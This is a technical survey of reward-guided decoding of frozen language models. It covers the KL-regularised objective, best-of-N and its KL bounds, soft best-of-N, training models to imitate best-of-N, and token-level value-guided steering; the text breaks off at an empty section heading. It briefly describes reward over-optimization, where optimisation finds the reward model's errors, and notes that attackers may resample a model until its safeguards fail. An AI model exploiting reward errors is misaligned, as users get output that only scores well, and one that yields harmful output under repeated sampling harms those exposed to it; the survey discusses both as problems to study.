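# Reward-guided decoding of frozen language models, and training that anticipates how a model will be sampled

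## Background: sampling, reward models and the price of leaving the base model

Reward-guided decoding methods steer a language model as it generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour). A separate function scores the text, and the decoder, the program that turns the model's probabilities into words, uses the scores to choose among finished responses or to adjust the probabilities for the next word. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. The main alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights until the model produces high-scoring text unaided. Both approaches usually aim at the same mathematical target, and much of the theory concerns how close each method comes to it.

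### Sampling from a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens generated so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to exp(logit). Plain sampling draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token.

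The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over complete responses to each prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Decoding starts from a policy called the base model, π_ref, which has usually already been fine-tuned on example conversations.

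Most systems also have a temperature setting, a number by which the decoder divides every logit before applying the softmax. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's distribution but keeps the tokens in the same order. Unlike a reward, it adds no information about which response people would prefer.

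### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one themselves. Developers therefore show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, record the choices, and fit a reward model r(x, y) that gives each response a single number. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

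P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards imply an even split among annotators, a gap of 1 implies that 73% choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for the prompt and response together (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

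Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. A reward of 3 can therefore mean different levels of quality on different prompts.

The reward model is a proxy for the true reward, meaning what people actually want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give several reasons why the two differ. In the RLHF studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and with the researchers 63% and 77% of the time, which casts doubt on the idea of one correct answer. Those studies also recruited annotators from only one or two regions of the world. Reward models also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that receive a high score for no good reason. Optimisation makes this last problem worse, because a search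 for high scores will find the reward model's errors along with the good responses.

Some rewards are not learned. In one experiment in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the logarithm of response length as the reward. This reward has little practical use, but it is clear what it measures.

### What KL divergence measures, and why anyone penalises it

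Korbak and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to maximize expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or spreads it over a few that tie. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this loss of variety, because the policy would still give only one answer, or a few, to each prompt.

The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

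KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At 10 nats, the steered policy's responses are, in geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the base model. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats, citing earlier evidence that policies beyond that value overfit the reward. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, software can estimate the divergence by running both models over the same generated text and adding up the differences in token log-probability.

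KL matters mainly as a proxy for two harms that are harder to measure, and how good a proxy it is has to be tested. One harm is the loss of the base model's abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and recorded the drop on unrelated benchmarks. KL from the base model, measured only on the new task, predicted the drop fairly well. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variance, compared with 96% in a toy problem with images of digits. For the toy problem, the paper also constructed training labels that solved the new task at the smallest possible KL, and training on those labels caused the least forgetting. That is better evidence than a correlation, though it comes from a very small network.

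*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and lost performance. The correlation, pooled over models, methods and datasets, was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Both studies also measured KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the base model's responses, while the commonly used penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the new policy's responses. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the common penalty is heavy on text that is improbable under the base model and light on the loss of good responses that the base model used to give. If a policy discards half of the base model's probability mass and rescales the rest, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite.

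When the model is frozen, the loss is reversible, because turning off the steering restores the base model. The concern is then the quality of the outputs users receive while the steering is on.

The other harm is that the policy can score higher on the proxy reward without improving on the true one. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty partly on this ground, since a reward model is accurate mainly on text similar to its training data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training for long chains of reasoning omits the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), however, kept the penalty in reasoning training because it made long runs more stable,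 and periodically replaced the reference model with a newer snapshot so that the penalty would not stall progress.

### The objective and its solution

Putting reward and penalty together gives the KL-regularised objective. For each prompt, find the policy π that maximises

expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. It is often more convenient to work with its inverse, λ = 1/β, which is the strength of the reward. The problem looks like one that needs a long search, but it has an exact solution that takes only a few lines to derive. Multiply the objective by λ and write both terms as one average over responses drawn from π:

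average of [λ r − log(π / π_ref)] = − average of log[π / (π_ref exp(λ r))].

The quantity π_ref exp(λ r) is a reweighted version of the base model, and it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define the tilted distribution

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Substituting this into the line above turns the objective, still multiplied by λ, into

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_λ).

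The first term does not depend on π. The second term, including its minus sign, is at most zero, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum.

The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and control theory in the 2000s. Dymetman remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Temperature sampling has the same form, with a uniform distribution as the base, the logits as the rewards and β as the temperature. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the base model is the prior, exp(λ r) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

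*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states that a policy π's regret, its shortfall from the best attainable value, is exactly β × KL(π ‖ π_λ), so approximate methods can be judged by their divergence from π_λ. Dymetman also shows that among all distributions with the same expected reward, the tilted distribution has the smallest divergence from the base. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) set a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty and reach the same family of solutions. They add that any method that stays within the limit and comes within ε of the best expected reward has a divergence of at most λε from the tilted distribution.

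Tilting multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a response with probability zero stays at zero at any reward strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β shrinks towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the best responses among those the base model supports. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) concludes that optimisation under a strong penalty mostly makes rare good responses common. The base model's coverage, meaning the probability it gives to good responses before steering, therefore limits what steering can achieve at an acceptable divergence.

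### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a base model can give three responses to a prompt. Response A has probability 0.6 and reward 0, response B has probability 0.3 and reward 1, and response C has probability 0.1 and reward 2. At λ = 1 the reweighted values are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each value by their sum, about 2.15, gives the tilted probabilities. The probabilities for λ = 3 are calculated in the same way.

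| | Base model | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 0) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Probability of B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Probability of C (reward 2) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| Win rate against the base model | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The last row uses the win rate, a measure that appears throughout the experimental literature. It is how often a response from one policy beats a response from another under a given judge, with ties counting half. The win rate depends only on how the judge ranks responses, so the arbitrary scale of the reward does not affect it. The judge here is the reward itself, but experiments often use a separate judge because a win rate computed with the reward model reflects that model's mistakes.

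The further the policy moves from the base model, the more divergence each unit of extra reward requires. The first 0.56 of extra reward adds 0.30 nats, and the next 0.78 adds another 1.39. A policy that always produced C would have an expected reward of 2 and a divergence of 2.30 nats, the natural logarithm of 10.

A cruder method is to return response C on a random 38% of requests and sample from the base model on the rest. This reaches the same expected reward as the tilt at λ = 1, but its divergence from the base model is 0.38 nats instead of 0.30.

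Now suppose the reward model is wrong about C, and people value it no more than A. The true expected reward is then the probability of B, which rises from 0.30 to 0.38 at λ = 1 but falls to 0.13 at λ = 3. Researchers call this over-optimization, where the true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

### Changing the weights or changing the decoding

The tilted distribution is easy to compute by hand for three responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Computing the sum Z over all of them is infeasible, so practical methods have to approximate the tilted distribution.

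RLHF does so by changing the weights. The model generates responses, the reward model scores each one at its end, and the training program subtracts a penalty at every token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this penalty as approximately β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the model being trained and the base model assign to that token. The program then updates the weights to make better-scoring responses more likely. Direct Preference Optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the tilted formula to fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods produce a single new model that takes no more compute to run than the old one, but its reward and reward strength are fixed until someone retrains it.

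Decoding methods leave π_ref frozen and apply the reward at each request. Korbak and colleagues describe training and decoding as two standard ways of approximating the same posterior, where training fits a distribution to it and decoding draws samples that resemble it. Decoding is appealing mostly because it is flexible. An operator can change λ or switch to another reward from one request to the next without retraining the base model. Some methods also don't need access to the weights. Choosing among complete responses requires only the ability to sample them, whereas steering individual tokens requires at least the model's next-token probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the Bayesian reading of the objective to agents built on models that outsiders can query but cannot modify.

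Using a reward to guide an unchanged model requires extra computation for every response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a brute-force version, sampling 8,192 responses per prompt and weighting each by the exponential of its scaled reward. This approximates the tilted distribution without training, but so much sampling is impractical in a chat service, even if it is feasible in a study. The method also cannot give weight to a response that was not sampled.

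How well can a decoder approximate the tilted distribution with a realistic number of samples or scorer calls? Does its gain in reward persist when the reward model is imperfect or the base model changes?

A separate difficulty is that the objective above values a policy by the average reward of one plain sample. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe in *InfAlign* that deployed systems rarely use a model this way. A system may draw many responses and keep the best, or take a vote, and someone trying to break a model's safeguards may resample until it produces something harmful. This mismatch raises the questions of what goes wrong when training assumes a single draw, and how the training objective should change to match the way the model is sampled.

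## Best-of-N: choosing among complete responses

Best-of-N draws N complete responses independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It approximates the tilted distribution without computing any part of its formula. The operator chooses only N and the reward model.

### The policy that best-of-N creates

Returning the highest-reward response from N draws is equivalent to sampling once from a different policy. The formula for that policy uses the calibrated reward u(x, y), which is the fraction of the base model's responses to prompt x that have a lower reward than y, with ties counting half. A response with the median reward has u = 0.5.

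Suppose for now that rewards are continuous, so that ties and repeated responses never occur. The calibrated reward of one base-model response is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all responses lie in the bottom tenth, and so on up the scale. The highest of N such values is below t only if all N of them are, which has probability tᴺ. Differentiating gives a density of N tᴺ⁻¹, and so the best-of-N policy is

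π_N(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × N × u(x, y)ᴺ⁻¹.

With N = 4, the very best responses are four times as probable as under the base model. A median response is half as probable, and one at the tenth percentile is 0.4% as probable.

The win rate against one base-model response is the average of u under this policy, which is the integral of N uᴺ from 0 to 1, or N/(N+1). The same answer follows from symmetry. Take N + 1 draws from the base model and call one of them the opponent. The opponent is the best of the group with probability 1/(N+1), and best-of-N wins the rest of the time.

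For the KL divergence, the log-ratio of the two policies is log N + (N−1) log u. Under best-of-N the average of log u is −1/N, which gives

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N.

Neither result depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward model, as long as that same reward model is also the judge.

| N | Win rate against the base model | KL from the base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
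| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Papers from 2020 onwards used log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower, because a language model has finitely many responses of any given length and some may be highly probable. The exact probability that best-of-N returns y is Fᴺ − Gᴺ, where F is the probability that a response sampled from the base model scores no higher than y, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

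Their simplest example has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one only if all N draws are bad, so as N grows it returns the good one almost every time. The divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit and already gives 1.84 at N = 16. The win rate levels off too, at 75%, because the base model produces the good response half the time and ties count half. N/(N+1) is therefore also an upper bound on the win rate.

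The three-response example from the background section is a milder case. Responses A, B and C had probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13, B with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.53, and C with probability 0.34. The divergence is 0.52 nats instead of 0.64, and the win rate is 76.0% instead of 80.0%.

The gap matters when the N draws often repeat the same response. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For N = 64 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long, open-ended answers easily meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. With the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. Beirami and colleagues describe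 their test prompts as cherry-picked, so the results show that the problem can occur but give little evidence of how often it does.

For such cases the paper proposes an estimate based on ε, the base model's probability for the response that best-of-N actually returned:

(1−ε)ᴺ [log N + (N−1) log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)ᴺ] log([1 − (1−ε)ᴺ] / ε).

When ε is tiny, this reduces to the old formula, and when N is large, it approaches log(1/ε). Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. A single estimate can still be far off when the best response is so rare that it appears in only some batches of N.

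Studies that used the old formula to plot best-of-N's reward or win rate against divergence overstated the divergence, so the method's true curves are at least as good as the published ones.

### Why it is nearly optimal

A policy's win rate against the base model is its average calibrated reward. Finding the highest win rate at a given divergence is therefore the KL-regularised problem of the background section with u in place of r, and its solution is a tilt, π_ref × exp(c u) / Z, for some strength c. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out its properties for continuous rewards:

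win rate = [(c−1)eᶜ + 1] / [c(eᶜ − 1)],

KL = [(c−1)eᶜ + 1] / (eᶜ − 1) − log[(eᶜ − 1)/c].

Setting the second expression to 0.636 nats to match best-of-4 gives c ≈ 4.92. The first expression then gives a win rate of 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. The gap is widest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum wins 67.6%. By N = 16, the gap is about 0.01 percentage points.

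Rewriting the factor uᴺ⁻¹ as exp((N−1) log u) shows why. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that best-of-N is itself an exact tilt, with log u as the reward and N − 1 as the reward strength. Near the top of the scale, log u is almost equal to u − 1, so best-of-N and the win-rate optimum give similar weights to the responses they return most often. They differ at the bottom, where log u falls towards minus infinity. The win-rate optimum matching best-of-4 leaves a tenth-percentile response with about 6% of its base probability, while best-of-4 leaves it with 0.4%. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-N is more robust to a flawed reward model because it penalizes bad responses so heavily and uses ranks instead of raw scores.

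Best-of-N can be nearly optimal in win rate without being nearly optimal in average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Only the rarest response has a high reward, but best-of-N uses just the ranking, so much of its divergence comes from making the mediocre response more likely. Best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.24 at 0.42 nats, while the ordinary tilt by raw reward reaches 0.32 at the same divergence. Best-of-N stays clearly below the optimal curve in this example until N is about 50. The right standard depends on what the reward measures. Gui and colleagues defend the win rate for rewards learned from pairwise choices, but accept that it is a poor measure when the reward has a meaningful absolute scale, so that a large win should count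 for more than a small one.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless found a setting in which best-of-N also matches the tilt by raw reward. They assume that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, and that a response's reward is the sum of bounded rewards for its tokens. They take N = exp(mδ) samples, where m is the response length and δ is a fixed divergence budget per token. As m grows, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the optimal policy with total budget mδ tends to zero.

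These conditions are far from practice. Real tokens depend on one another, and a budget of 0.1 nats per token on a 100-token response would already require 22,000 samples. The result also concerns divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the response length. Their numerical check is in some ways more encouraging. For randomly chosen base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, the total divergence between best-of-N and the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it reached up to 0.5 nats. The check probably looks so much better because random rewards seldom resemble the lopsided example above.

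### What it costs

Generating and scoring N responses takes about N times the compute of one, while the divergence grows only with log N, so each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 takes almost 16 times the compute and raises the win rate from 98.5% to 99.9%. Reaching a divergence of D nats takes roughly exp(D + 1) samples, so 10 nats, the upper end of the range that Mudgal and colleagues considered, would take about 60,000. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute, so a given set of machines still serves only about 1/N as many requests.

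*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes the same slow growth in terms of reward strength, λ. Under strong assumptions, best-of-N resembles a tilt by raw reward, with λ equal to leading order to √(2 log N) divided by the spread of the rewards. Raising N from 4 to 1,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles λ.

If compute is the main constraint, other rules can do better than best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues compare it with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps drawing until a response passes a reward threshold. If a fraction w of base-model responses pass, this method needs 1/w draws on average, has a divergence of log(1/w) and wins with probability 1 − w/2. With w = 1/4, it uses four draws on average, like best-of-4, and wins 87.5% of the time instead of 80%, but its divergence is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. At a divergence of 0.64 nats it would win only about 74% of the time, so best-of-N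 is better when divergence is the main constraint.

A large N also makes best-of-N more likely to select a response that the reward model overrates, and past some N the true quality of the selected responses can fall.

### Soft best-of-N

With plain best-of-N, the only way to change how far the policy moves is to change N, in whole steps. Soft best-of-N adds a continuous control. The system draws N responses y₁, …, y_N as before, but then picks one at random, choosing yᵢ with probability

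exp(λ r(x, yᵢ)) / [exp(λ r(x, y₁)) + … + exp(λ r(x, y_N))].

At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the method is equivalent to sampling once from the base model. As λ grows without limit, it becomes best-of-N. If λ stays fixed while N grows, the output distribution converges to the tilted distribution π_λ, because the candidates represent the base model more and more accurately and the random choice weights them exactly as the tilt requires.

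*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the error that remains at finite N by showing that KL(π_λ ‖ soft best-of-N) is at most log(1 + V/N), where V is the variance of exp(λ r) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. In the three-response example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, V is 0.78 at λ = 1 and 6.4 at λ = 3. With 64 samples, the bound is 0.012 nats at λ = 1 and 0.10 nats at λ = 3. Strong steering needs more samples because it relies on rare responses that a small batch may not contain.

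For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also gives a rule that doesn't require knowing the variance: the error is at most ε nats whenever λ ≤ log(1 + 4Nε). With 64 samples and an acceptable error of 0.1 nats, λ can therefore be as high as about 3.3. The expected reward also converges to that of the tilted distribution, with a relative shortfall of at most M/(M + N), where M + 1 is the largest possible value of exp(λ r) divided by its average under the base model.

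These bounds are valid guarantees and fall as 1/N, but the paper's claim that the divergence cannot in general fall faster looks too pessimistic. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, and exp(λ) = 3, direct calculation gives divergences of 0.035, 0.0077 and 0.0017 nats at N = 2, 4 and 8. The divergence therefore falls by more than a factor of four each time N doubles.

Soft best-of-N fixes best-of-N's weakness with lopsided rewards by using the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. But this makes it sensitive to the reward model's arbitrary scale, which best-of-N ignores, so a value of λ that is mild for one reward model may be extreme for another. It also saves no computation, because the system still generates and scores all N responses.

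### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Several groups have tried to do the extra computation once, in training, by fine-tuning a model so that a single sample from it resembles the output of best-of-N. The obvious way is to generate best-of-N responses and train on them as ordinary examples, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models. In principle this converges to the best-of-N policy π_N, because it minimises KL(π_N ‖ π), where π is the model in training. However, Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the base model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, likewise found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence.

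Gui and colleagues' remedy, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the N responses, which best-of-N throws away. They show that under the exact best-of-N policy the log-odds of the best response over the worst exceed the base model's log-odds, on average, by

(N−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)).

For N = 8 this is about 18.1 nats. BoNBoN penalises the squared difference between the trained model's log-odds gain and this target, and adds the ordinary loss on the best responses. Both terms are necessary. With the log-odds term alone, a model can reach the target by making both the best and worst responses less probable, as long as the worst falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

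BoNBoN was tested on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia, an open model of 2.8 billion parameters. In dialogue it reached a win rate of about 85%, close to the theoretical 88.9% of best-of-8. Direct Preference Optimization and a related method, IPO, could reach similar win rates, but only with settings that nearly doubled the average response length. The same off-the-shelf reward model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the model learned to imitate the selection, but not whether people would prefer its answers.

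Variational best-of-N, the method of Amini and colleagues, minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π_N). For continuous rewards this is the same as maximising

(N−1) × average of log u − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is RLHF with the logarithm of the calibrated reward in place of the raw reward. N now works as a setting for the strength of the penalty, so a larger N does not require more samples. The training program does need to know how each response ranks among the base model's responses, which it estimates by sampling. In the sentiment experiments the estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600, and even 32 samples, which took ten minutes on one graphics processor, gave competitive results.

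In those experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews. They pooled the fine-tuned models from four methods and identified the ones that no other model beat on both divergence and win rate. Of these, 50% came from variational best-of-N, 42% from Direct Preference Optimization, and 4% each from BoNBoN and PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. When average reward replaced win rate, variational best-of-N again supplied 50%, and PPO came second with 33%. BoNBoN did better in its own paper. Both teams also fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, and each again reported the best overall results for its own method. Each team ran the rival methods itself, so neither paper establishes which imitation method is best.

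BOND, from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines both directions of the KL divergence between the trained model π and the best-of-N distribution π_N. Minimising KL(π_N ‖ π) pushes the model to cover everything best-of-N might return, but may spread it too widely. Minimising KL(π ‖ π_N) pushes it towards responses best-of-N strongly favours, but may reduce variety. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the calibrated reward about as much as minimising KL(π ‖ π_N) alone.

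Their practical version, J-BOND, avoids choosing a large N by using the fact that taking the best of N from a policy that is already best-of-N gives best-of-N². It repeatedly trains the model towards the best of two samples from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the model's past weights. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. Each step needs only one sample from the current model and two from the anchor. The current model's sample receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples and zero otherwise. A response of median quality loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which exactly matches the theory's log u.

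On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, J-BOND achieved more reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, at each of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models, and BOND is the only one of the three methods here whose paper reports use in a released model family.

### What imitation gives up

Models trained to imitate best-of-N do not perform as well as best-of-N itself. In Amini and colleagues' summarisation experiment, with N = 100, actual best-of-N had the highest win rate and average reward at every temperature. Variational best-of-N came closest among the trained models, and clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but not at 0.75 and 1. Models trained on posts from Reddit's relationship forums did about equally well on posts from other forums, so unfamiliar material does not explain the shortfall.

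Training a model to imitate best-of-N also fixes the reward and N in its weights, so the model must be retrained if preferences change. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the same drawback in other training methods. Best-of-N scores N responses to each request and returns the highest-scoring one, whereas a single sample from an imitating model may be bad and is returned without being scored.

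An operator can restore that check by sampling several responses from the trained model and selecting again. If the trained model imitated best-of-8 perfectly, the best of 4 of its samples would match best-of-32 from the base model. None of the three objectives accounts for this second selection, and a model trained to anticipate it may need a different reward.

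## Steering each token with a value function

Best-of-N generates N complete responses and discards all but one. Token-level methods write a single response and use the reward to shift the probabilities of each token along the way. If x is the prompt, y is the text so far and z is a candidate for the next token, almost all of these methods follow the rule

π(z | x, y) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y) × exp(λ × score(x, y, z)).

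The score is for the unfinished response, or prefix, with z added to the end. The symbol ∝ means the decoder divides the products by their sum so the probabilities add up to one. That sum has one term per token in the vocabulary, so it is easy to compute, unlike the sum Z over all possible responses in the tilted distribution.

Suppose two tokens have base probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and scores of 0 and 1. At λ = 2, the rule changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Adding the same number to both scores would not change the result, because only the difference between them matters. Many decoders reduce computation by scoring only the k most probable tokens and dropping the rest.

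The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. An ordinary reward model rates finished responses, and it isn't obvious how to rate an unfinished one.

### Applying a reward model to unfinished text

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores each extended prefix with an ordinary reward model, as if the prefix were a finished response. It needs no new training and can use any existing reward model.

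The weakness of this approach is that Bradley–Terry training compares only finished responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit these comparisons perfectly while giving prefixes any values. In the paper's extreme example, the model scores every prefix zero and gives the correct reward only at the last token. A decoder using this model would sample from the base model until the final token, when it is too late to change much.

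The theorem shows what the training data leave undetermined, but real networks need not behave this badly. A network that has learned to recognise a rude response will probably also give a low score to a rude opening. In the same paper, ARGS raised the average reward of summaries of Reddit posts from −0.11 to 1.57, so the scores on prefixes carried some information, although nothing in the training guaranteed it.

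Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes directly. It cuts the preferred and rejected responses in each pair to their first i tokens, and assumes that the prefix of the preferred response is also the better prefix. The loss for length i is

−log σ(r(x, first i tokens of the preferred response) − r(x, first i tokens of the rejected response)),

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores then reflects how often responses beginning with one prefix beat responses beginning with the other in the preference data.

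PARGS still doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. The paper shows that PARGS's next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two policies, one optimal for prefixes of length i and the other for prefixes of length i − 1. The two policies solve separate optimisation problems, so in general no single RLHF policy matches both.

The experiments compared PARGS with ARGS and best-of-10, using a separate reward model as the judge. PARGS had a higher average reward than ARGS on summarisation, dialogue and general instructions, although the gap in dialogue was smaller than the standard errors. It roughly matched best-of-10 on summaries (2.36 against 2.20) but scored far lower in dialogue (−0.88 against 0.17) and on general instructions (0.21 against 1.15). GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern. It rated PARGS above best-of-10 on 55% of summaries, but on only 36% of dialogues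 and 29% of instructions, with ties on another 11% and 19% respectively.

### Predicting how the response will end

A more direct way to score a prefix is to predict the quality of the finished response. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, uses a classifier that reads a prefix and estimates the probability that the completed text will have some desired property, such as a formal tone. Bayes' rule then gives

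P(next token is z | x, y, success) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y) × P(success | x, y, z).

This is the general rule with λ = 1 and the logarithm of the predicted probability as the score.

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, extends the idea to any numerical reward. Its score is the value function V(x, y), the average reward of the finished response if the base model completes the prefix y. At each step, the method looks for next-token probabilities π that maximise

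λ × [average of V(x, y, z) over tokens z drawn from π − V(x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence compares the two distributions over the next token only. This has the same form as the KL-regularised objective for whole responses, with tokens in place of responses and V in place of the reward. The same derivation therefore applies, and the unique optimum is π_ref(z | x, y) × exp(λ V(x, y, z)), renormalised.

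Computing V exactly would require averaging over every possible completion, so Mudgal and colleagues train a prefix scorer V_θ to predict it. They give two ways to train it.

CD-FUDGE samples complete responses from the base model, scores each one, and trains V_θ to predict the final reward r from every prefix of the response. The loss for one response is

½ × sum over prefixes of [V_θ(x, prefix) − r(x, full response)]².

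The reward for a single response is a noisy estimate of the value of its first few words, because the base model could have continued them differently. But predicting the mean minimises average squared error, so with enough samples the scorer learns V, the average reward over the base model's continuations of each prefix. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on these noisy targets converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values as targets.

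CD-Q, the second method, uses the fact that the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later. This is a Bellman identity, a standard tool in reinforcement learning, and it supplies a training target:

- For an unfinished prefix, the target is the sum over z of π_ref(z | x, y) × V_θ(x, y, z).
- For a finished response, the target is its reward r.

CD-Q trains the scorer to minimize the squared error between its prediction and the target, treating the target as fixed at each step even though it depends on V_θ. Information about the final reward spreads backwards from the end of the response to earlier tokens. The training responses can come from any source, whereas CD-FUDGE needs samples from the base model. But CD-Q has to run the base model during training to get the next-token probabilities, and because its targets depend on the scorer's own estimates, early errors can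 spread from one prefix to another.

### Why the best token-by-token policy is not the best overall

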